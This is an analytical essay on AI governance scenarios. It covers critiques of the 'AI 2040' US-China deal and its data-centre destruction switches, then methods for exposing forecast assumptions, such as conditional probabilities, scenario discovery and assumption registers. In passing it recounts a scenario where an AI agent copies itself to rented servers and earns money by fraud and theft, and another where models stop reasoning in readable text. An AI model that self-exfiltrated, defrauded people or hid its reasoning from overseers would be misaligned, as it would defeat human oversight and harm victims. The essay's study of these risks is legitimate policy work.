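| Nobody destroys the data centres over an unrelated quarrel | Partly | Yes | Yes | A government mentions the switches in a trade dispute |
| AI companies stay in private hands | No, according to a reader | For spreading power | Yes | A major party proposes nationalisation |

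The last row comes from a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. The commenter thought a candidate who promised to take over the AI companies would win more support than one who promised a complicated treaty, and was surprised that the scenario left this out. The omission is odder because *AI 2027*, by the same group, has a president force American AI companies into a partly nationalised project. An international deal could survive nationalisation, since inspectors can also visit state-owned data centres. But an American president who controlled all the country's leading AI would be the kind of concentration of power that the plan is meant to prevent.

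### Each country with the other's strengths

Friedman mainly objects that the plan gives each government abilities that only the other one has. The American president directs private companies and rearranges the country's computing infrastructure, as the Chinese government might. China accepts independent audits and publishes its research, which would be easier to imagine in the United States. Capacity is specific to a task, so neither government's record on other tasks shows that it could do what the plan requires.

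The American half of the argument is a little too strong, because the withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that an American president has more power over AI companies than Friedman suggests. But rebuilding data centres and admitting Chinese inspectors is a much bigger task, and would involve Congress and probably the courts. On the Chinese half, no comparable evidence supports the plan. Friedman points out that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry that foreigners can't inspect.

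He also thinks the timetable is too short. By his account, the project concedes in its own assessment that many of the necessary monitoring systems don't exist yet and that core work on several has not started or is behind schedule. In the story, the systems go from prototypes to worldwide use in about three years.

Other countries get little attention. Astral Codex Ten describes the chip supply chain as lying in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and expects them to bargain for security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits. They would surely ask for something, but it is less clear whether they could refuse for long if Washington and Beijing agreed. Canada and Mongolia might also object to hosting data centres placed there partly so that a neighbour can seize them.

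Washington may reject a deal that China would like. Commenters on Forethought's critique single out its argument that the plan empowers China, and one asks how to design a deal that preserves the present balance. Friedman sees the problem on both sides, because a deal that kept the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. The commitment problem makes this worse, because Plan A deliberately helps followers catch up, and the threat of compute destruction has to make up for what the leader loses.

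### Who decides

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critique that found no decision procedures in the plan, takes its main example from the story. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and both countries eventually ban it. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

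A co-author replied in the comments that the group had debated how much structure to impose and had deliberately left the deal loose. Governments would handle disputes case by case, which he still considered a large improvement on the present, and he invited the critic to propose something better. The critic answered that governments would not sign a deal this loose, because it would let a rival cripple their economy at will, and that risk is more definite than the one they now face from AI.

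The critic has the stronger argument. Suppose a breach by the United States does 10 units of damage to China, and destroying the data centres would do 100 because China would lose its own as well. China then has no reason to use the switches over one breach, and ten breaches in a row might do as much damage as the destruction without any one of them justifying it. The deal needs penalties harsher than a phone call but milder than ending the digital economy. Publishing evidence of a violation doesn't provide them, since someone still has to decide that it was a violation and penalise the violator.

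Powerful AI systems may eventually help enforce agreements between states. The blog Bayesian Investor quotes that hope, but expects the systems' enforcement abilities to be "pretty weak" when Plan A needs them. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AIs enforce the treaties, so this difficulty doesn't arise. *AI 2040* postpones superintelligence, so people have to enforce agreements for eleven years.

Another worry about the switches is that no instrument can detect that a rival is about to build a superintelligence, as radar detects missiles, and experts would disagree about the signs. The critic therefore expects governments to fear that a country will use the switches for some other reason, for example because its own economy relies less on AI. Friedman adds that the data centres would be tempting targets in a false alarm. Kokotajlo replies to Lawfare that without switches, frightened governments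 might fire missiles at the same buildings, which would be worse. That is a good argument for having switches once a deal exists, but it doesn't show that a government would agree to build them.

China might also not think it needs a deal. In the scenario, it signs because it is falling behind, but the critic puts the American lead at about eight months and isn't sure it will grow. The author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, and added that the United States would then have more. This is true, but both countries have to agree. If only the country that is behind wants a deal, the American lead has to be large enough to frighten China and small enough for the United States to doubt that it will win.

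The critic's remaining objection is about privacy. Kokotajlo says that data centres serving customers would be watched no more closely than they are today. The critic replies that the monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask an AI. Under the plan's limits, only about one chip in a million would be barred from ever storing customers' requests. The author offered to raise that share and said the plan would still work. If so, the delay doesn't depend on the limit, though the plan's other aim of keeping power spread out may.

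Dividing up the benefits could cause as much trouble as banning research. By 2032 the Consortium also limits how many robots each country may build, and the American share is 80 million. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that these limits will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to split the total.

### Whether assuming government action defeats the stress test

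The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040* as a way of "stress-testing" its recommendations, and Friedman replies that a stress test can't assume the political change they depend on. He is only partly right, because a prescriptive scenario may assume that governments take the recommended action, without first proving that they will, in order to work out what happens next.

The AI Futures Project makes the same distinction between implementing the plan and its effects, but the parties have to keep implementing an eleven-year agreement after 2029. The United States has to keep its side through the elections of 2032 and 2036, and the Consortium has to keep making sensible decisions. If all of that counts as implementation, the story assumes success in the part most likely to fail. The critic complained of being unable to tell the story's predictions from its hopes, and an auditor has the same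 difficulty.

The story can still reveal faults in other parts of the plan, such as the order of events, even if nobody believes that governments would adopt it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regrets having almost nothing important happen before the deal, because he now thinks China would be more likely to sign if the United States had already begun to regulate its own companies.

AI 2040 doesn't test whether the deal would survive if its members followed their own interests. The estimate of 48 percent shows that this question was considered, but in the published story the deal survives. A harder test would keep the signing in 2029 and then let the characters act on their interests. An American candidate could win in 2032 by promising to leave, or a Chinese ministry could hide a data centre. The plan would pass if superintelligence were still delayed until 2040 in most of these versions.

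## How forecasters should show which assumptions matter

Most readers of *AI 2040* will see only the version in which the deal survives. They may not know which events that ending depends on, because a story presents those events in the same way as incidental ones. Forecasters can mark the difference in several ways.

### How detail changes people's estimates

Adding a detail to a story can only make it less likely, because the detail has to happen along with everything else, but it often makes the story more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union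 would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended in the same year. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times the 0.14 percent for the suspension alone.

Students made the same kind of error. In April 1982, 245 undergraduates in British Columbia estimated the chances of disasters in the following year. Those asked about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people estimated the chance at 2.2 percent on average. Those asked about a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood estimated it at 3.1 percent.

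Nobody in these experiments saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The results also can't show which estimate was wrong. Analysts who read only about the suspension may have guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland. That would favour scenarios, and Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

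Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and the first, higher estimate raises the second. Someone who reads that a legislature banned large training runs after a frightening accident may judge how likely a ban is after such an accident and forget to consider how likely the accident was.

Writing several scenarios instead of one can also make forecasts less accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine many possible futures for Canada, including ways it might break up, and for the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), which summarises the results from Tetlock's book, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent. The experts also became less accurate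 because they had raised their estimates for events that didn't happen. The effect was strongest among open-minded specialists in the subject, who usually forecast better than experts committed to one theory.

If the excess were spread evenly, an outcome that an expert put at 40 percent should be about 25 percent (40 ÷ 1.58). It probably isn't, because vivid futures are likely to be inflated more than dull ones. A speaker in a transcript on Edge, a site that publishes talks by scientists, treats a total above 100 percent as a "warning sign". Forecasters who assign probabilities to scenarios should therefore make sure the scenarios can't overlap, add one called "something else", and check that the total is 100 percent. When a set has no probabilities, as in *AI Scenarios 2030*, readers have to form their own, and few will add them up.

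A set of scenarios can also share an assumption that nobody notices. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) cites a finding that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. It adds that even when decision makers receive several scenarios, they often fix on one.

### Ways of showing an assumption

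The simplest way to show which assumptions matter is to list them. *The future of AI* (Centre for Future Generations, 2025) opens each of its five scenarios with a list of baseline assumptions. Two of the four assumptions in "Diplomacy", in which governments cooperate on AI safety, concern institutions: that a widely publicised incident pushes governments to cooperate, and that public concern makes them act. In the story, an AI agent copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mostly by fraud and theft. Within months, governments agree at a summit in Washington to fund safety research together. A reader who doubts that such a small incident would change foreign policy can see from the list that the scenario depends on that assumption.

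The list covers much less of what happens after the story splits into two endings. In one ending, the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that licenses AI companies, and the International Atomic Energy Agency expands to enforce it because there is little time to create a new agency. This assumes that the agency's nuclear inspectors can quickly learn to inspect AI companies and that the US Senate will approve the treaty, but neither assumption is on the list. "Plateau", in which AI progress stalls, has four baseline assumptions about technology, adoption and investment, but one of its endings also assumes that the United States, the EU and China would hastily pass matching laws against publishing the largest models.

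Authors also make assumptions when they choose which scenarios to write. CFG began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations. One of the nine is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, make a binding agreement to restrict the development of advanced AI. Because this factor covers only whether the agreement is made, it doesn't distinguish a treaty that everyone obeys from one that everyone ignores.

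CFG helped readers by publishing its reasons for discarding combinations. It left out futures with powerful downloadable models but no large-scale misuse, and explained that it considered them less relevant to policy rather than unlikely. Without that explanation, a reader could easily mistake the omission for a forecast. The published reasons also let readers catch mistakes, such as CFG defining a narrow American lead over China as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another.

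Footnotes and supplements have more room for evidence than a list does, and *AI 2040* has a whole supplement on its assumptions. The best short example is a table in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind an economic model from Anthropic, which gives the source or basis of every input. Readers can see that the share of workers in office and professional jobs comes from a government survey, and that the modellers chose the share of AI work done without a person in 2030 themselves. But a table or footnote of this kind doesn't rank its entries, and people who read the story may never look at it.

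Branching endings make an important assumption harder to miss. *AI 2027* splits at a committee vote, so every reader sees that one institutional decision could change the outcome. But branching doesn't expose assumptions that both endings share, and the endings may differ in more than one way. In "Diplomacy", the treaty succeeds in the ending where researchers also discover how to tell whether an AI is being deceptive. In the other ending, trust between governments breaks down, and the leading models also stop reasoning in text that people can read. Readers can't tell whether the treaty would have worked without the discovery. A third ending, in which governments sign the treaty but researchers don't make the discovery, could fix this.

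Conditional probabilities show how much an assumption matters. Suppose that all three countries in the six-sentence story have already banned the largest training runs. A forecaster gives the ending, in which the first superintelligence obeys its operators, a 60 percent chance if the courts leave the ban in force for a year and a 10 percent chance if they don't. If the courts have a 70 percent chance of leaving it in force, the ending has a 45 percent chance overall (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10). A reader who accepts the forecaster's other estimates but lowers that 70 percent to 40 gets 30 percent for the ending. The forecaster might also give the ending a 46 percent chance if the regulator's engineers can test the model and 41 percent if they can't. The assumption about the courts changes the ending's probability by 50 points and the one about the engineers changes it by 5, so the forecaster should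 argue for the assumption about the courts.

A gap like this can overstate one institution's effect, because conditions tend to occur together. Courts may leave the ban alone mainly when the public is frightened, and a frightened public may also make companies more careful. In that case, public fear accounts for some of the 50 points. The negation test avoids this problem by changing one assumption and holding the rest fixed. The two methods can give different numbers, so forecasters should say which one they used.

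### Models that readers can adjust

In September 2026 Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presented a model that readers can operate themselves. They answer five questions about the coming years: which tasks AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much more productive it will make people, and how long displaced workers will take to find a new job. The model then works out growth, wages and unemployment in the United States in 2030.

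Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios and attach no probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The adjustable version is useful because people disagree so much about the inputs. In a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026, about 30 percent expected AI to save no time on a task suited to it, and 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half. A single story can't reflect both views, but with the model each group can enter its own and see what follows.

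None of the model's inputs represents a government. Anthropic states that the model leaves out policy responses, and Korinek and colleagues state that it omits political economy. This matters most in the extreme scenario, where workers' total income is almost the same as it would have been without AI and nearly all the extra wealth goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues point out that transfers could in principle leave everyone better off. Anyone who concludes from the model that office workers will be poorer is therefore assuming that no legislature arranges such transfers. The model's makers disclose this assumption, but readers can't change it to see what happens.

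A reader can try out a successful retraining scheme by changing the answer to the question about job searches. The model turns this answer into a measure of how easily displaced workers move to other kinds of work. The median respondent expected a search of about eight months, and a scheme that cut this to four would double the measure. But the model can't show what the scheme would cost, or whether anyone would set it up in time.

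Readers can't change some assumptions because they are built into the model's structure. The model doesn't include rapid progress in robotics. It also leaves out the feedback loop in which research speeds up automation and automation speeds up research, so no combination of answers can produce the explosive growth that some scenarios describe. Readers who adjust every control may wrongly think they have explored all the possibilities.

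| Method | What readers learn | What they still can't see | Can they vary an institution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List before the story | What the author takes for granted | How much each item matters, and what the endings add | No |
| Footnotes and supplements | Evidence and reasons | Which notes the ending depends on | No |
| Branching endings | One point where the story could turn | Whatever is the same in every branch | Only in the way the author chose |
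| Conditional probabilities | How far the forecast moves with each assumption | Reasons, and assumptions nobody listed | Yes, if it is one of the listed conditions |
| Adjustable model | How the result changes with each input | Assumptions built into the structure | Only if the model contains one |

### Searching a model for the conditions that matter

An adjustable model with ten inputs has too many settings to try by hand. Scenario discovery, a method that Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described in 2010, uses a computer to search them. The analyst picks a plausible range for each uncertain input and runs the model hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations. The analyst then decides what counts as a bad outcome and marks the runs that end in one. An algorithm looks for a "box", a set of limits on a few inputs that contains as many bad runs and as few good ones as possible.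 One common algorithm starts with a box containing all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one edge, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the proportion of bad runs among those left.

Coverage and density measure how good a box is. Coverage is the share of all bad runs that fall inside the box, and density is the share of runs inside the box that are bad.

Suppose an analyst runs a model of AI regulation 1,000 times, and 200 runs end badly. The algorithm finds a box of 180 runs that have both a regulator with fewer than 50 inspectors and a court that suspends the ban within nine months. The box contains 150 of the 200 bad runs, so its coverage is 75 percent. Those 150 are among 180 runs in the box, so its density is about 83 percent. Outside the box, only 50 of the other 820 runs end badly, about 6 percent. The analyst can then tell readers that two inputs account for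 most of the bad runs, however many inputs the model has.

Usually the analyst can increase coverage or density only by reducing the other. If looser limits produced a box of 300 runs with 180 bad ones, coverage would rise to 90 percent and density would fall to 60 percent. High coverage matters for a warning system that must not miss anything, while high density is needed to claim that certain conditions nearly always lead to disaster. Boxes with two or three limits are also much easier to explain than boxes with eight.

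These percentages are shares of model runs and aren't forecasts, because the computer samples every part of each range about equally often, however likely it is. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the real world falls inside the box, and the runs inside and outside the box are typical, the chance of a bad outcome is about 14 percent (0.1 × 83 + 0.9 × 6). That is well below the 20 percent of runs that ended badly.

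The computer can find only conditions that the model contains. If someone ran the economic model of Korinek and colleagues 1,000 times and counted unemployment above 10 percent as bad, the box might combine heavy automation with slow job changes. It couldn't include a legislature's failure to act, because the model has no legislature. The result would look like a finding that institutions don't matter, although nobody had tested whether they do. A modeller can add institutions as numbers, such as months until a law passes, inspectors hired per month or the share of chips that officials can't trace.

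The search results depend on which numbers the analyst uses. In the six-sentence story, the ending depends on how long the ban lasts before a court suspends it, which has to be at least twelve months for any ban that starts before the company finishes. A single limit on the length of the ban captures that rule exactly, but a box with separate limits on the start and suspension dates can only approximate it. Understanding the story therefore helps the analyst choose better numbers for the search.

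### A rule from intelligence analysis

Most scenarios have no model behind them, so forecasters have to separate assumptions from evidence in words. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in January 2015, already requires American intelligence analysts to distinguish the information they have from their own assumptions and judgements. They must state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in what they know. They must also explain how an error in the assumption would affect their conclusions and, where appropriate, name the developments that would change their judgements.

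In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, three days after the company launched one of them. This event is evidence, but the claim that the government could stop an unannounced training run just as quickly is an assumption, and the claim that a ban on such runs would therefore work is a judgement that depends on both. If a scenario combines all three in one sentence about officials who "move fast, as they did in 2026", readers may trust the assumption as much as the evidence.

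The directive also gives words of probability a numerical meaning, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. It separates how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in that judgement, and forbids analysts from combining the two in one sentence, as in "We are fairly confident that the courts will probably agree", which conveys neither clearly. A forecaster might give the courts a 70 percent chance of leaving the ban alone but have low confidence in that figure because there are hardly any similar cases.

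### The assumption register

An assumption register is a published list of a scenario's assumptions that gives the importance of each one, the forecaster's confidence in it, and its signposts. It works best on one page with the scenario's conclusion at the top, since an assumption's importance depends on that conclusion. The page should include only assumptions that could plausibly fail and would change the conclusion if they did. The forecaster can put the rest in a supplement.

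Here are three rows for the six-sentence story, whose conclusion is that the first superintelligence obeys its operators. The percentages are invented, and each is conditional on the rows above it being true.

| Claim | Role in the conclusion | Confidence | Evidence | Signpost | What changes if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company reports what its model can do | Nobody else knows, so nobody else can start a ban | 70% | OpenAI reported the Medicare breach without a legal duty, but took 83 days | The company refuses to promise the regulator advance notice | The company finishes in January 2030, a year too early |
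| All three countries ban the largest runs in time, and companies obey | One country without a ban is enough for someone to finish early | 40% | The US and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in 2026, but on no limits | By May 2029, one of the other two legislatures has no bill before it | A company there could finish in about January 2030 |
| Courts leave the first country's ban in force for a year | The company needs only nine more months of work | 70% | The withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, too short to tell us much | A judge agrees to an urgent hearing on suspending the ban | After a suspension in September 2029, the company finishes in June 2030, seven months too early |

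There is a 28 percent chance that the first two rows both hold. If they do, the ending has a 45 percent chance, as calculated earlier, so the whole route has a probability of about 13 percent. Few people would guess a figure that low from six confident sentences. The usual objections to multiplying steps apply, so the author should also consider whether the same ending could come about another way.

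The last column is the hardest to fill in and probably the most useful. An author who can't write anything there either hasn't tried the negation test or has found that the assumption doesn't matter, in which case the row can be deleted. The signposts need dates where possible, because an undated one such as "support for the ban weakens" could be true of almost any month.

The wording of the question also affects the confidence column. People made fewer of the errors Tversky and Kahneman studied when they estimated numbers of people instead of percentages. So an author could ask, "Out of 100 bans like this one, how many would still be in force after a year?" This brings to mind the bans that courts would suspend, though it is a strange question to ask about an event that has never happened.

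### Three complaints about registers

A register can spoil the story if it comes first. Anyone who reads the list before "Diplomacy" knows that a crisis is coming and that governments will respond by cooperating. Authors can avoid this by printing the register after the story and numbering each sentence that relies on one of its rows. The story may still become less persuasive, but some of its persuasiveness never came from evidence. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of an attorney who makes a case more convincing by adding guesses about the motive, although each guess can only make the account less probable.

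The complaint about false precision is more serious. Some foreign policy scholars and officials argue that numerical estimates give subjective judgements an illusion of rigour. The 70 percent for the courts might well deserve this criticism, and a range would be more honest. If the author writes "likely", in the directive's sense of 55 to 80 percent, the ending has a 38 to 50 percent chance once the bans are in place. Readers can then check whether any of their decisions depend on where in that range the true chance lies. But an author who never mentions the courts is in effect putting the chance that they leave the ban alone at 100 percent, which is more precise than any forecaster could justify.

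Many people won't read the register, so an author can put its most important row in the summary as a plain sentence, such as "This ending depends on the courts leaving the ban in force for a year." Journalists who read only the summary may then repeat it. Critics and other forecasters are more likely to use the full register, because it saves them from guessing what the author assumed.

Researchers could use the method from Istanbul to test whether a register changes what ordinary readers believe. They could randomly assign readers to three groups. The first would estimate the chance of the bare outcome, that the first superintelligence obeys its operators. The second would estimate the chance of the full story, and the third would do the same with the register beside it. If the second group gave a higher figure than the first, the story's detail would have misled its readers. The register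 would have worked if the third group gave a lower figure than the first, as it should, because the full story requires more events than the outcome alone.
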